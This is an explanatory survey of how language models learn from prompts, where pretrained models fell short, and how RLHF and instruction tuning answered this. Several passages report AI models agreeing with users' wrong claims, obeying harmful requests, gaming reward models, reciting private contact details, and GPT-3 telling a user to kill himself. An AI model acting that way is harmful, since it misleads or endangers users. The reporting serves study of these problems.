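GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". In Xie and colleagues' account, the model's prediction averages over the possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose the concept "name, then nationality" has a 10% probability before any examples, and each example is five times as likely under this concept as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 9 and grow fivefold with each example, so the concept's probability rises to 36% after one example, 74% after two and 93% after three. By then, the concept contributes most of the prediction. The model doesn't need an explicit program for Bayes' rule, because anything that predicts themed documents perfectly must behave this way.

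One obstacle is that prompts do not look like ordinary documents. In a biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the error still approaches the lowest possible value as examples are added, provided each example gives more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" (2021) tested small models on artificial text. The documents came from five random processes, each moving between hidden states and producing tokens according to its own probabilities. Models trained on these documents learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. This learning depended on the hidden concepts in the training data, which suggests that it comes partly from the coherence of long documents. LSTMs also learned in context,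 so the ability does not require a transformer. Larger models did better even when their pretraining loss was the same, so the loss did not fully determine how well a model used examples.

The theory fits Min and colleagues' results well. Sentences of the right kind are evidence for the concept even if their labels are wrong, whereas sentences from unrelated text are not. But the proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt already occurs in the pretraining data, and it is hard to see how a random rule about 16 numbers could.

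### Attention as a learning algorithm

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg et al. (2022) trained transformers from scratch on numbers instead of text, to study learning without prior knowledge. Each prompt contained inputs and outputs of a random linear function, followed by a new input. After training, the model predicted the outputs of functions it had never seen about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. Transformers could also learn decision trees and small neural networks from examples in the prompt. Their parameters stayed fixed as they did this, which suggests they were running something like a learning algorithm.

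von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed what that algorithm could be. Take N examples with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, and a linear model that predicts Wx. Its squared error is

L(W) = (1/2N) × Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent lowers this error by changing W a little at a time. One step with learning rate η changes it by

ΔW = −(η/N) × Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

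If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

ŷ = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer can compute the same sum. For each earlier token, attention compares a "key" from that token with a "query" from the current one, and uses the result to weight that token's "value". With xᵢ as the key, x as the query and yᵢ as the value, the weighted values add up to ŷ, apart from the constant factor.

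Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. The sum is 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30. Dividing a learning rate of 0.4 by the number of examples gives a factor of 0.2, so the prediction is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is correct. At half that learning rate, the prediction after one step would be only 3. Problems with several inputs generally need more than one step, and each further layer can carry out another.

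Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether attention, which can carry out gradient descent, learns to do so in training. They trained a single attention layer on random linear functions, and its predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no other weights would make such a layer do better. Deeper models beat plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the error curving more sharply in some directions than in others.

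All of this evidence comes from toy models. The derivation omits the softmax that real attention uses to turn comparisons into weights, and it puts each input and its output in one token. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticises such analyses for relying on these simplifications. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

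Models can learn from examples in a prompt without being trained to predict from left to right. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fill in a missing output using the examples on both sides. These models learned simple functions from examples about as well as a GPT-2-style transformer did.

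### Copying with induction heads

A simpler mechanism completes patterns by copying. An attention layer contains several heads, which each select and move information separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described a copying mechanism in small two-layer transformers and called it the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then linked it to in-context learning in models of many sizes. Take the text "Anna Keller phoned. Later Anna", with whole words as tokens:

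1. At "Keller", a head in the first layer copies information from the previous token, so the numbers for "Keller" now also record that "Anna" came before it.
2. At the second "Anna", a head in the second layer searches for a token that came after "Anna", and finds "Keller".
3. The head copies "Keller" forward, which makes it the likely next token.

In a few-shot prompt, a model applying the same steps at the last "Sentiment:" would find the labels that followed the earlier ones. This could contribute to the bias towards frequent labels that Zhao and colleagues measured. But copying alone cannot produce "Polish" after "Marie Curie was", since "Polish" does not appear in the prompt.

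Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that induction heads could be a special case of their gradient step. When inputs and outputs were separate tokens, their trained models first combined each input with its output, much as the first head attaches "Anna" to "Keller". Later layers could then compare the new input with the combined tokens.

### How examples add up in large models

When a large pretrained model is prompted with example pairs, such as countries and their capitals, a small set of attention heads produces a vector at the last token that represents the task. This is called a function vector, or sometimes a task vector. Removing the output of these heads makes in-context learning collapse. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model carry out the task.

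Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, investigated how a model builds this vector from separate examples. They worked with models of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. To isolate one example's contribution, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw only on that example and the new input. They then compared the full vector v with a weighted sum of the separate vectors:

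v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each weight depended only on an example's position in the prompt and was the same for all prompts in a batch. Even so, in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the weighted sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vector on average. Inserting the sum into prompts without examples also recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the model's internal numbers changed its answers.

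In ordinary prompts, the heads gave more weight to later examples, which fits the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues had found. Wang and colleagues then mixed in ambiguous examples. In a past-tense task, "cut → cut" would be ambiguous because it also fits the rule "repeat the word". In one task with such examples, the three unambiguous examples out of ten received 32% of the attention when information could not pass between examples, and 61% when it could. The model therefore uses earlier examples to identify which ones are informative.

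This differs from the gradient-descent account, where an example's weight depends on how similar its input is to the new one. In these pretrained models, an example's weight depended more on how clearly it identified the task. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that adding vectors also explains some older findings, since more examples would add little once several had set the direction, and errors from wrong labels might partly cancel out.

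The tasks in the function-vector experiments were simple mappings between words, most of which a model could have learned in pretraining. Function vectors are therefore a better account of how a model selects a known task than of how it learns a new one.

### Learning numerical functions

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested how existing language models learn functions from examples in a prompt. They gave Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 inputs and outputs of a random function, written as text, and asked for the output at a new point. The functions varied in smoothness, and the outputs contained random noise.

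The models were compared with two other methods. One copies the output of the nearest earlier input. The other, Gaussian process regression, is given the type of random function that produced the data, so its predictions should be nearly the best possible. The models' error fell as examples accumulated, stayed well below that of copying and often approached that of Gaussian process regression. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

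Beating the copying method is weak evidence. In the settings Akata and colleagues report, the noise varied as much as the function, so always answering with the average would do at least as well as copying. The models' performance also approached that of the Gaussian process, which is better evidence, particularly for smooth functions, where nearby points are more informative. For some rough functions, the models did slightly better than the Gaussian process after a few examples. This would be impossible if the Gaussian process were optimal, so that baseline is only approximate.

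The models' predictions also looked more suited to rough functions than smooth ones, but the measurement may partly explain this. When Akata and colleagues applied the same test to Gaussian processes biased towards smooth functions, it classified their predictions as rough too. A correction reversed the result in some cases, though the models still seemed biased towards functions that change over short distances. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted this bias, so training can change how a model generalises from the examples in its prompt.

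Models could not have memorised these random functions, so they must do some learning, in the ordinary sense, from the prompt. How they do this is still unclear. The gradient-descent account explains similar behaviour in toy models, but nobody has shown that Qwen 3 uses the same algorithm. Work on function vectors has so far covered only mappings between words.

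## Where pretrained models fell short of what users wanted, 2020–2026

A base model continues a text in whatever way its training data makes likely. A user who types a request wants an answer that is useful, true and harmless. Suppose the request is:

```
Write a short poem about the sea.
```

Sentences like this often appear on web pages in lists of writing exercises, so a base model may continue with more of them:

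```
Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper.
Write a letter to yourself in ten years' time.
```

This is a good prediction and a useless reply. Even when a model does answer, the answer may be false.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished two causes of false answers that scale should affect in opposite ways. GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. A model with a lower loss should make fewer such mistakes. GPT-3 also answered that you will have seven years of bad luck if you smash a mirror. People often write this, so better prediction of web text could make the answer more likely. Lin and colleagues called false answers of this second kind imitative falsehoods.

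### Following instructions

GPT-3 often needed examples before it could follow an instruction. When symbols were inserted into words, for instance, it could restore most of the words after seeing examples, but few from the instruction alone. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 model based on GPT-3, largely to fix this problem.

Scale reduces this failure, since zero-shot scores rose with model size on most of the GPT-3 tests. Recent base models usually follow simple formatting instructions. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions followed by "Answer with a single letter only." Most wrote a letter nearly every time, though Mistral's model gave no letter on up to a tenth of the four-option questions. The prompts ended with "Answer:", which makes other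 continuations unlikely, whereas a request for a poem gives a base model much less indication of what should come next.

### Common misconceptions

The TruthfulQA benchmark contains 817 short questions that some people would answer falsely, on 38 subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The prompt contained a few unrelated trivia questions with answers, and Lin and colleagues judged the models' replies themselves.

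An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so a model could score 100% on truthfulness by always writing "No comment". Answers were therefore also rated on whether they were informative. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
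|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

False answers rose from 63% to 80% as the models grew. However, much of the smallest model's truthfulness came from uninformative answers, such as "You smash a mirror" in response to the question about the mirror. The larger models gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative. They replaced the smallest model's empty answers with specific ones, but most of these were wrong.

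Lin and colleagues had chosen over half the questions because the largest GPT-3 failed them, which could have produced the trend of larger models answering less truthfully. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, notes that this choice lowers GPT-3's score but that other model families show the same pattern. The trend also appeared, in weaker form, on the 380 questions that nobody had tried on GPT-3. On those questions, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters, and was 0.28 at 175 billion. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The trend therefore came mostly from the misconceptions rather than from how the questions were phrased.

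*Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tracked eight Pythia base models through training. On multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell as model size and the number of training tokens increased, and it fell faster in the larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies this pattern as "unwanted imitation".

The tendency of larger models to be less truthful did not last. In January 2025 the TruthfulQA team's *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reported that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Even base models seemed to improve with scale, although they did much worse than chat models with similar scores on general tests. The improvement in base models counts against Lin and colleagues' prediction that larger models would imitate more falsehoods. One possible reason for it is that a better predictor can identify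 the prompt as a quiz with correct answers rather than a page of folklore. The team was unsure whether base models had also improved at writing their own answers, which was the original test.

Multiple-choice scores also call for caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question, because the wrong options tended to resemble one another. The TruthfulQA team then made a version with two similar-looking options per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it, which suggests they had not relied on this pattern, but this is only moderate evidence because random guessing scores 50% with two options and about 23% with the original set. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, still found that six surface features could separate many true TruthfulQA answers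 from false ones.

### Toxic continuations

In *RealToxicityPrompts* (September 2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues measured how often models produce abusive text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and used the first half of each as a prompt. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective, an automated classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful. They counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

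| Model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, 117 million parameters | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 87% | 50% |

If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts would mean that 2.7% of continuations were toxic. The average is higher if the risk varies between prompts. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a later model, says that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is a serious problem for many applications. It also reports that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of the prompt.

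GPT-3 was no better at avoiding toxic text than a GPT-2 model over a thousand times smaller. OpenAI had built GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's, which suggests that the data was the cause. Gehman and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 further. Training on non-toxic web pages lowered the 48% in the table to 23%, and training on toxic pages raised it to 77%. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the original 48% only to 43%.

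The classifier overestimates the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English, and its labels matched the researchers' judgements on 80 of 100 GPT-2 outputs. These errors affect the absolute toxicity rates more than the comparison between models.

### Social bias

Brown and colleagues looked for bias by having GPT-3 complete neutral sentences. After "The [occupation] was a", it gave male words a higher probability than female words for 83% of 388 occupations. The imbalance grew when they changed the opening to "The competent [occupation] was a". They also generated texts about people of different races and scored the words as positive or negative. Texts about Black people had the lowest scores in five of the seven models they analysed, and the differences between races were only slightly narrower in larger models. The models used words such as "violent" and "terrorism"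 more often with Islam than with other religions.

A model that predicts text well has to reproduce how people write about occupations and religions, so there is no reason to expect these associations to disappear as loss falls. The word scores are a rough measure, since a factual passage about slavery contains many negative words. It is also hard to define an unbiased model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3. Several participants doubted that any definition could be universal, because appropriate language depends so much on context, and some thought that companies such as OpenAI had no standing to decide for society.

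### Reciting training data

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 could reproduce passages from its training data. Many researchers had assumed that it memorised very little because its loss was only about 10% lower on its training pages than on other pages, but that average could hide individual memorised passages. Carlini and colleagues generated texts with the largest GPT-2 and ranked them by signs of copying, such as text that GPT-2 predicted very well but that an ordinary compression program could not shorten much. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 contained passages from the training data, which OpenAI helped to confirm. Forty-six of them named people outside the news, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details.

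Larger models memorised more of their training data. One training document listed web addresses, some of them many times. Given the start of an address, the largest GPT-2 could complete every one that occurred at least 33 times. The medium-sized model completed about half of these, and the smallest completed none.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how memorization changes with model size in GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile, a public 825 GB text collection. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and checked whether its most likely continuation reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Their main sample had a much higher share of repeated passages than the Pile as a whole, so the results show trends rather than typical rates. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages reproduced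 by 19 percentage points.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models had memorised the passages or were just better at predicting them. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. It completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Models also reproduce more of their training text when the prompt is longer. A model with 6 billion parameters reproduced 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens of the original and 65% when prompted with 450. A test with short prompts can therefore miss much of what a model has stored. In the 2020 experiments, GPT-2 continued "3.14159" correctly for 25 digits, but for 799 digits when "pi is" came first.

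How much later models memorised varies widely from book to book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) again found more copying in larger models, in the Llama 2 family.

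Removing duplicates from the training text lets developers reduce copying without giving up scale. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that it can cut memorisation by up to ten times and also improves prediction. Some copying remains, because models sometimes memorise passages that occur only a few times.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to adopt a user's view, even a wrong one. Many researchers blame it on training with human preferences, as in RLHF, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. According to Yao and colleagues, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that a user had stated in the prompt, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A 2023 study of Google's PaLM also found sycophancy in base models with at least 62 billion parameters. But OpenAI's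 base models showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on them.

Yao and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from counting changed answers. Whether a suggestion changes an answer depends both on how strongly it moves the model and on how far ahead the original answer was. They measured the lead of the correct answer over the suggested wrong one as

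gap = ln p(correct) − ln p(suggested)

and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 20%, a gap of 1.1. A push of 1.2 makes the wrong answer slightly more likely, and the model changes its answer. If a second model starts at 95% and 1%, its gap is 4.6. The same push leaves it at 3.4, and it still answers correctly. A count of changed answers would make the second model look immune.

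By this measure, all four base models in the study moved towards claims in the prompt. Merely mentioning an option raised its probability. Attributing the claim to a professor or to the user multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about a further 2.7. Attributing it to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had little more effect than a bare mention. In further tests with models of up to 72 billion parameters, the effect was about the same at every model size.

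This deference makes sense for a model trained to predict text, because when an expert in a text says the answer is B, the rest of the text is more likely to treat B as the answer. Yao and colleagues tested only factual questions, so their results do not establish how strongly base models agree with political or philosophical opinions.

However, when the user objected only after the base models had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", they mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its own base model did.

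### Why even a good predictor gets rare facts wrong

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated models would still generate some false statements even if their training data contained no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from patterns in the data.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, including repeats, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the training text. Alan Turing devised this estimate of how much a sample has missed.

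A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things really occur, must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays absent from its training data. It has no basis for choosing among 365 dates for these people, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements, and the model will be wrong about a fifth of the time when it writes about birthdays. A larger network would not change this, and more text would help only if it repeated the rare facts.

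The proof sets no such limit for facts that appear several times or for systematic ones such as sums. Kalai and Vempala point out that it therefore does not explain why models often invented references to books and articles.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a later paper by Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors, sorts base models' errors by cause. Besides arbitrary facts, the causes include tasks that a model represents poorly, such as counting the letters in a word, and falsehoods in the training text, such as conspiracy theories. Better models should make fewer errors on poorly represented tasks. Errors that repeat falsehoods from the training text are the imitative falsehoods that Lin and colleagues described.

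The proof does not imply that every language model must invent facts, because a model that answers "I don't know" makes no false statement. It does show why pretraining will not teach a model to answer this way. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so a model that put "I don't know" in its place would predict their text less accurately. Developers therefore have to teach models to abstain after pretraining. They can build on the model's own probabilities, which even in GPT-2 gave some indication of which answers were correct.

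### From shortcomings to an alignment problem

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people want. Until about 2020, much of it dealt with agents that act in the world, such as a robot with a badly designed goal. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) that systems that only produce text deserved the same attention. One of their examples came from doctors who had tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients. When asked "Should I kill myself?", GPT-3 replied "I think you should".

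Kenton and colleagues traced such behaviour to misspecification, a gap between what designers intend and what they build. Designers want a helpful system but train it to predict web text, which is full of errors and prejudice. Filtering the text only partly helps. They also warned that models' outputs would end up on the web and then in later training data, reinforcing existing mistakes.

Under their definition, a system deceives people, even without intending to, if it leads them to act on something untrue and their response benefits the system, for instance by lowering its loss. An untruth that brings no such benefit is only an error. GPT-3's claim about broken mirrors was an error, because nobody's reaction to it could affect the pretraining loss. The distinction matters more for systems trained on people's reactions, since those systems can gain from being convincing.

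In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned the complaints into a goal. They worked at Anthropic, and they called an AI aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless":

- A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details and points out when a request is ill-conceived.
- An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of confidence and does not misrepresent its own abilities.
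- A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and refuses to assist with dangerous acts.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that these aims can conflict, for example when a user wants help harming somebody. They also thought the time for purely theoretical work had passed, because researchers could now test methods directly on general-purpose models.

### Could better prompts have solved the problem?

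A base model can imitate many kinds of speaker, and some of its failures may only show that the prompt didn't specify which kind to imitate. Askell and colleagues tested this idea with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, knowledgeable assistant. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without much refinement. With this prompt, their models got better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies, and the benefit grew with model size. The models often avoided harmful behaviour even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing anything. The prompt made small models worse at other tasks but left the largest, with 52 billion parameters, about as capable as before.

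Askell and colleagues also trained models to give the same probabilities without the prompt as they had given with it, a method they called context distillation. Lin and colleagues report that, among the largest of these models, performance on multiple-choice TruthfulQA improved with size, whereas Anthropic's models without the distilled prompt got worse as they grew, as GPT-3 had. So part of the trend in TruthfulQA came from how people had prompted the models.

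A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the share of GPT-3's written answers that were true from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Nearly all the gain in true answers came from answers that avoided the question, which is still an improvement for a user who would otherwise have believed a false answer. The best prompt, which asked for longer answers, brought the share that were both true and informative to 24.0%.

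To reduce toxicity, Gehman and colleagues tried a method similar to prompting. They trained GPT-2 further on documents labelled as toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic label in front of each test prompt. The share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 44%. A long prompt might do more for a large model, since this model was small and the label was one word.

Prompting does even less to fix memorisation and gaps in rare facts. A prompt can make a model less likely to recite a memorised phone number, but the number remains in the model's parameters, and another prompt could extract it. An instruction cannot supply a birthday the model never learned, though it may lead the model to answer that it doesn't know.

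The objection is therefore strongest for ignored instructions and weaker for the other failures. Askell and colleagues themselves expected prompting to have limits, because it may only lead a model to imitate a mixture of the people in its training data. For example, a model that imitates an honest human assistant may offer to book a flight, which the human could do but the model cannot.

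## How alignment training answered those shortcomings, 2022–2026

Better prompts corrected only some of base models' failings, so developers who wanted a more dependable assistant trained the models further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which grew out of research on robots and video games. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT.

### Learning from people's choices

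Some goals are easier to recognise than to define. Nobody has a formula for a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and trained a network, now called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

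P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

When the reward model gave two clips of the robot equal scores, it predicted a 50% chance that a person would prefer the first. If the first clip scored one point higher, the predicted chance rose to 73%. The robot then practised by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores replacing a person's judgements. About an hour of human judgements was enough to teach it a backflip.

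Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. They used 5,000 human choices to teach it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where models trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

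Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained and monitored their labellers much more closely in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the original Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. About five points of the feedback models' score came from their summaries being longer.

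The team also tested what happened when it optimised a model more strongly for reward. The summaries improved at first. With further optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to the examples people judged in its training data.

### Tuning on instructions

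In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google instead fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on labelled examples written as instructions. They collected 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each, with wordings such as "Please translate this sentence to French". To test the model on unfamiliar tasks, they sorted the datasets into 12 clusters and left the whole cluster being tested out of training. The model tested on natural language inference, for example, was trained on translation and sentiment analysis but not on inference.

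The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets and its few-shot scores on 10. Training on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions gave much worse results on new tasks. FLAN gained little on tasks that already consisted of finishing a sentence, beating its base model on only three of seven such tests. Instruction tuning also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

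*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes T0, a similar model with 11 billion parameters. Thirty-six volunteers from 24 institutions contributed prompts in varied wordings. T0 is about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3, but it matched or beat GPT-3's zero-shot results on 9 of 11 datasets from tasks left out of T0's training. The result is compatible with FLAN's because the FLAN team tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters. T0's different architecture may also have helped.

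### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Neither project dealt much with what customers asked GPT-3 to do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of requests to OpenAI's models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example replies and judge the models' replies, mostly to prompts customers had submitted.

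In the first step, the contractors wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The loss function was the same as in pretraining, but the text now consisted of requests followed by good answers.

The second step produced a reward model with 6 billion parameters. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies. Nine replies give 36 pairs, and the loss averages over all of them:

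loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the reply the contractor preferred, y₋ is the other reply, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This is Christiano and colleagues' formula in another form. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the preferred reply scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

In the third step, the model from step one wrote replies to about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase

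r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the model now gives to its reply and π₀ is the probability it gave before this step. The second term penalises drifting from the starting model. With an invented β of 0.1, a reply that has become a thousand times more likely costs 0.69 points of reward, so it is worth learning only if the reward model rates it at least that much higher. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that the reward model can judge, and discourages it from always giving the same reply.

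Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute for GPT-3.

### What improved and what did not

The contractors preferred the replies of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. They also preferred InstructGPT in nearly four out of five comparisons with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN or T0 datasets. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT's advantage was not limited to the labellers who had helped train it.

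InstructGPT could also follow kinds of instructions that were rare in its fine-tuning data. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. But Ouyang and colleagues picked such examples by hand, and InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages.

InstructGPT's results on honesty were positive but uneven. On tasks that required using only information from a given text, it made things up in 21% of its replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it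 gave several theories before adding that there was no evidence for them.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, the difference disappeared, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more than GPT-3. Training had made the model more likely to follow instructions, not less able to produce abuse. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and they described the model's obedience to harmful requests as perhaps its greatest limitation.

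InstructGPT was about as socially biased as GPT-3 in tests that compared the probabilities of paired sentences differing in, for example, a person's gender. An unbiased model would give both sentences the same probability. Instructing InstructGPT to be respectful widened the gap between them, apparently because it made the model more certain of its outputs in general.

A model trained on preferences also depends on whose preferences it learns. OpenAI's contractors, mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, followed the company's written guidelines and agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

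#### Losses on standard tasks

RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some things it could do before, including French-to-English translation and two reading comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", and feared that a high one would tempt developers to use unaligned models. Their remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining into the third step by adding

γ × ln π(pretraining text)

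to the quantity that training increases, where γ sets its weight. This reduced the losses on every test without making the replies less popular, and on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the model overtook GPT-3. It still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the penalty for drift instead never fully recovered the scores and cost much more reward.

Alignment methods can lower a model's benchmark performance even without reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues found that scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, dropped slightly when they put their assistant prompt before the test. Scores also dropped slightly when they instead trained the model to behave as if it had been given the prompt.

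### How much tuning a base model needs

InstructGPT's training took little compute, which suggested that it mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) stated this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with users.

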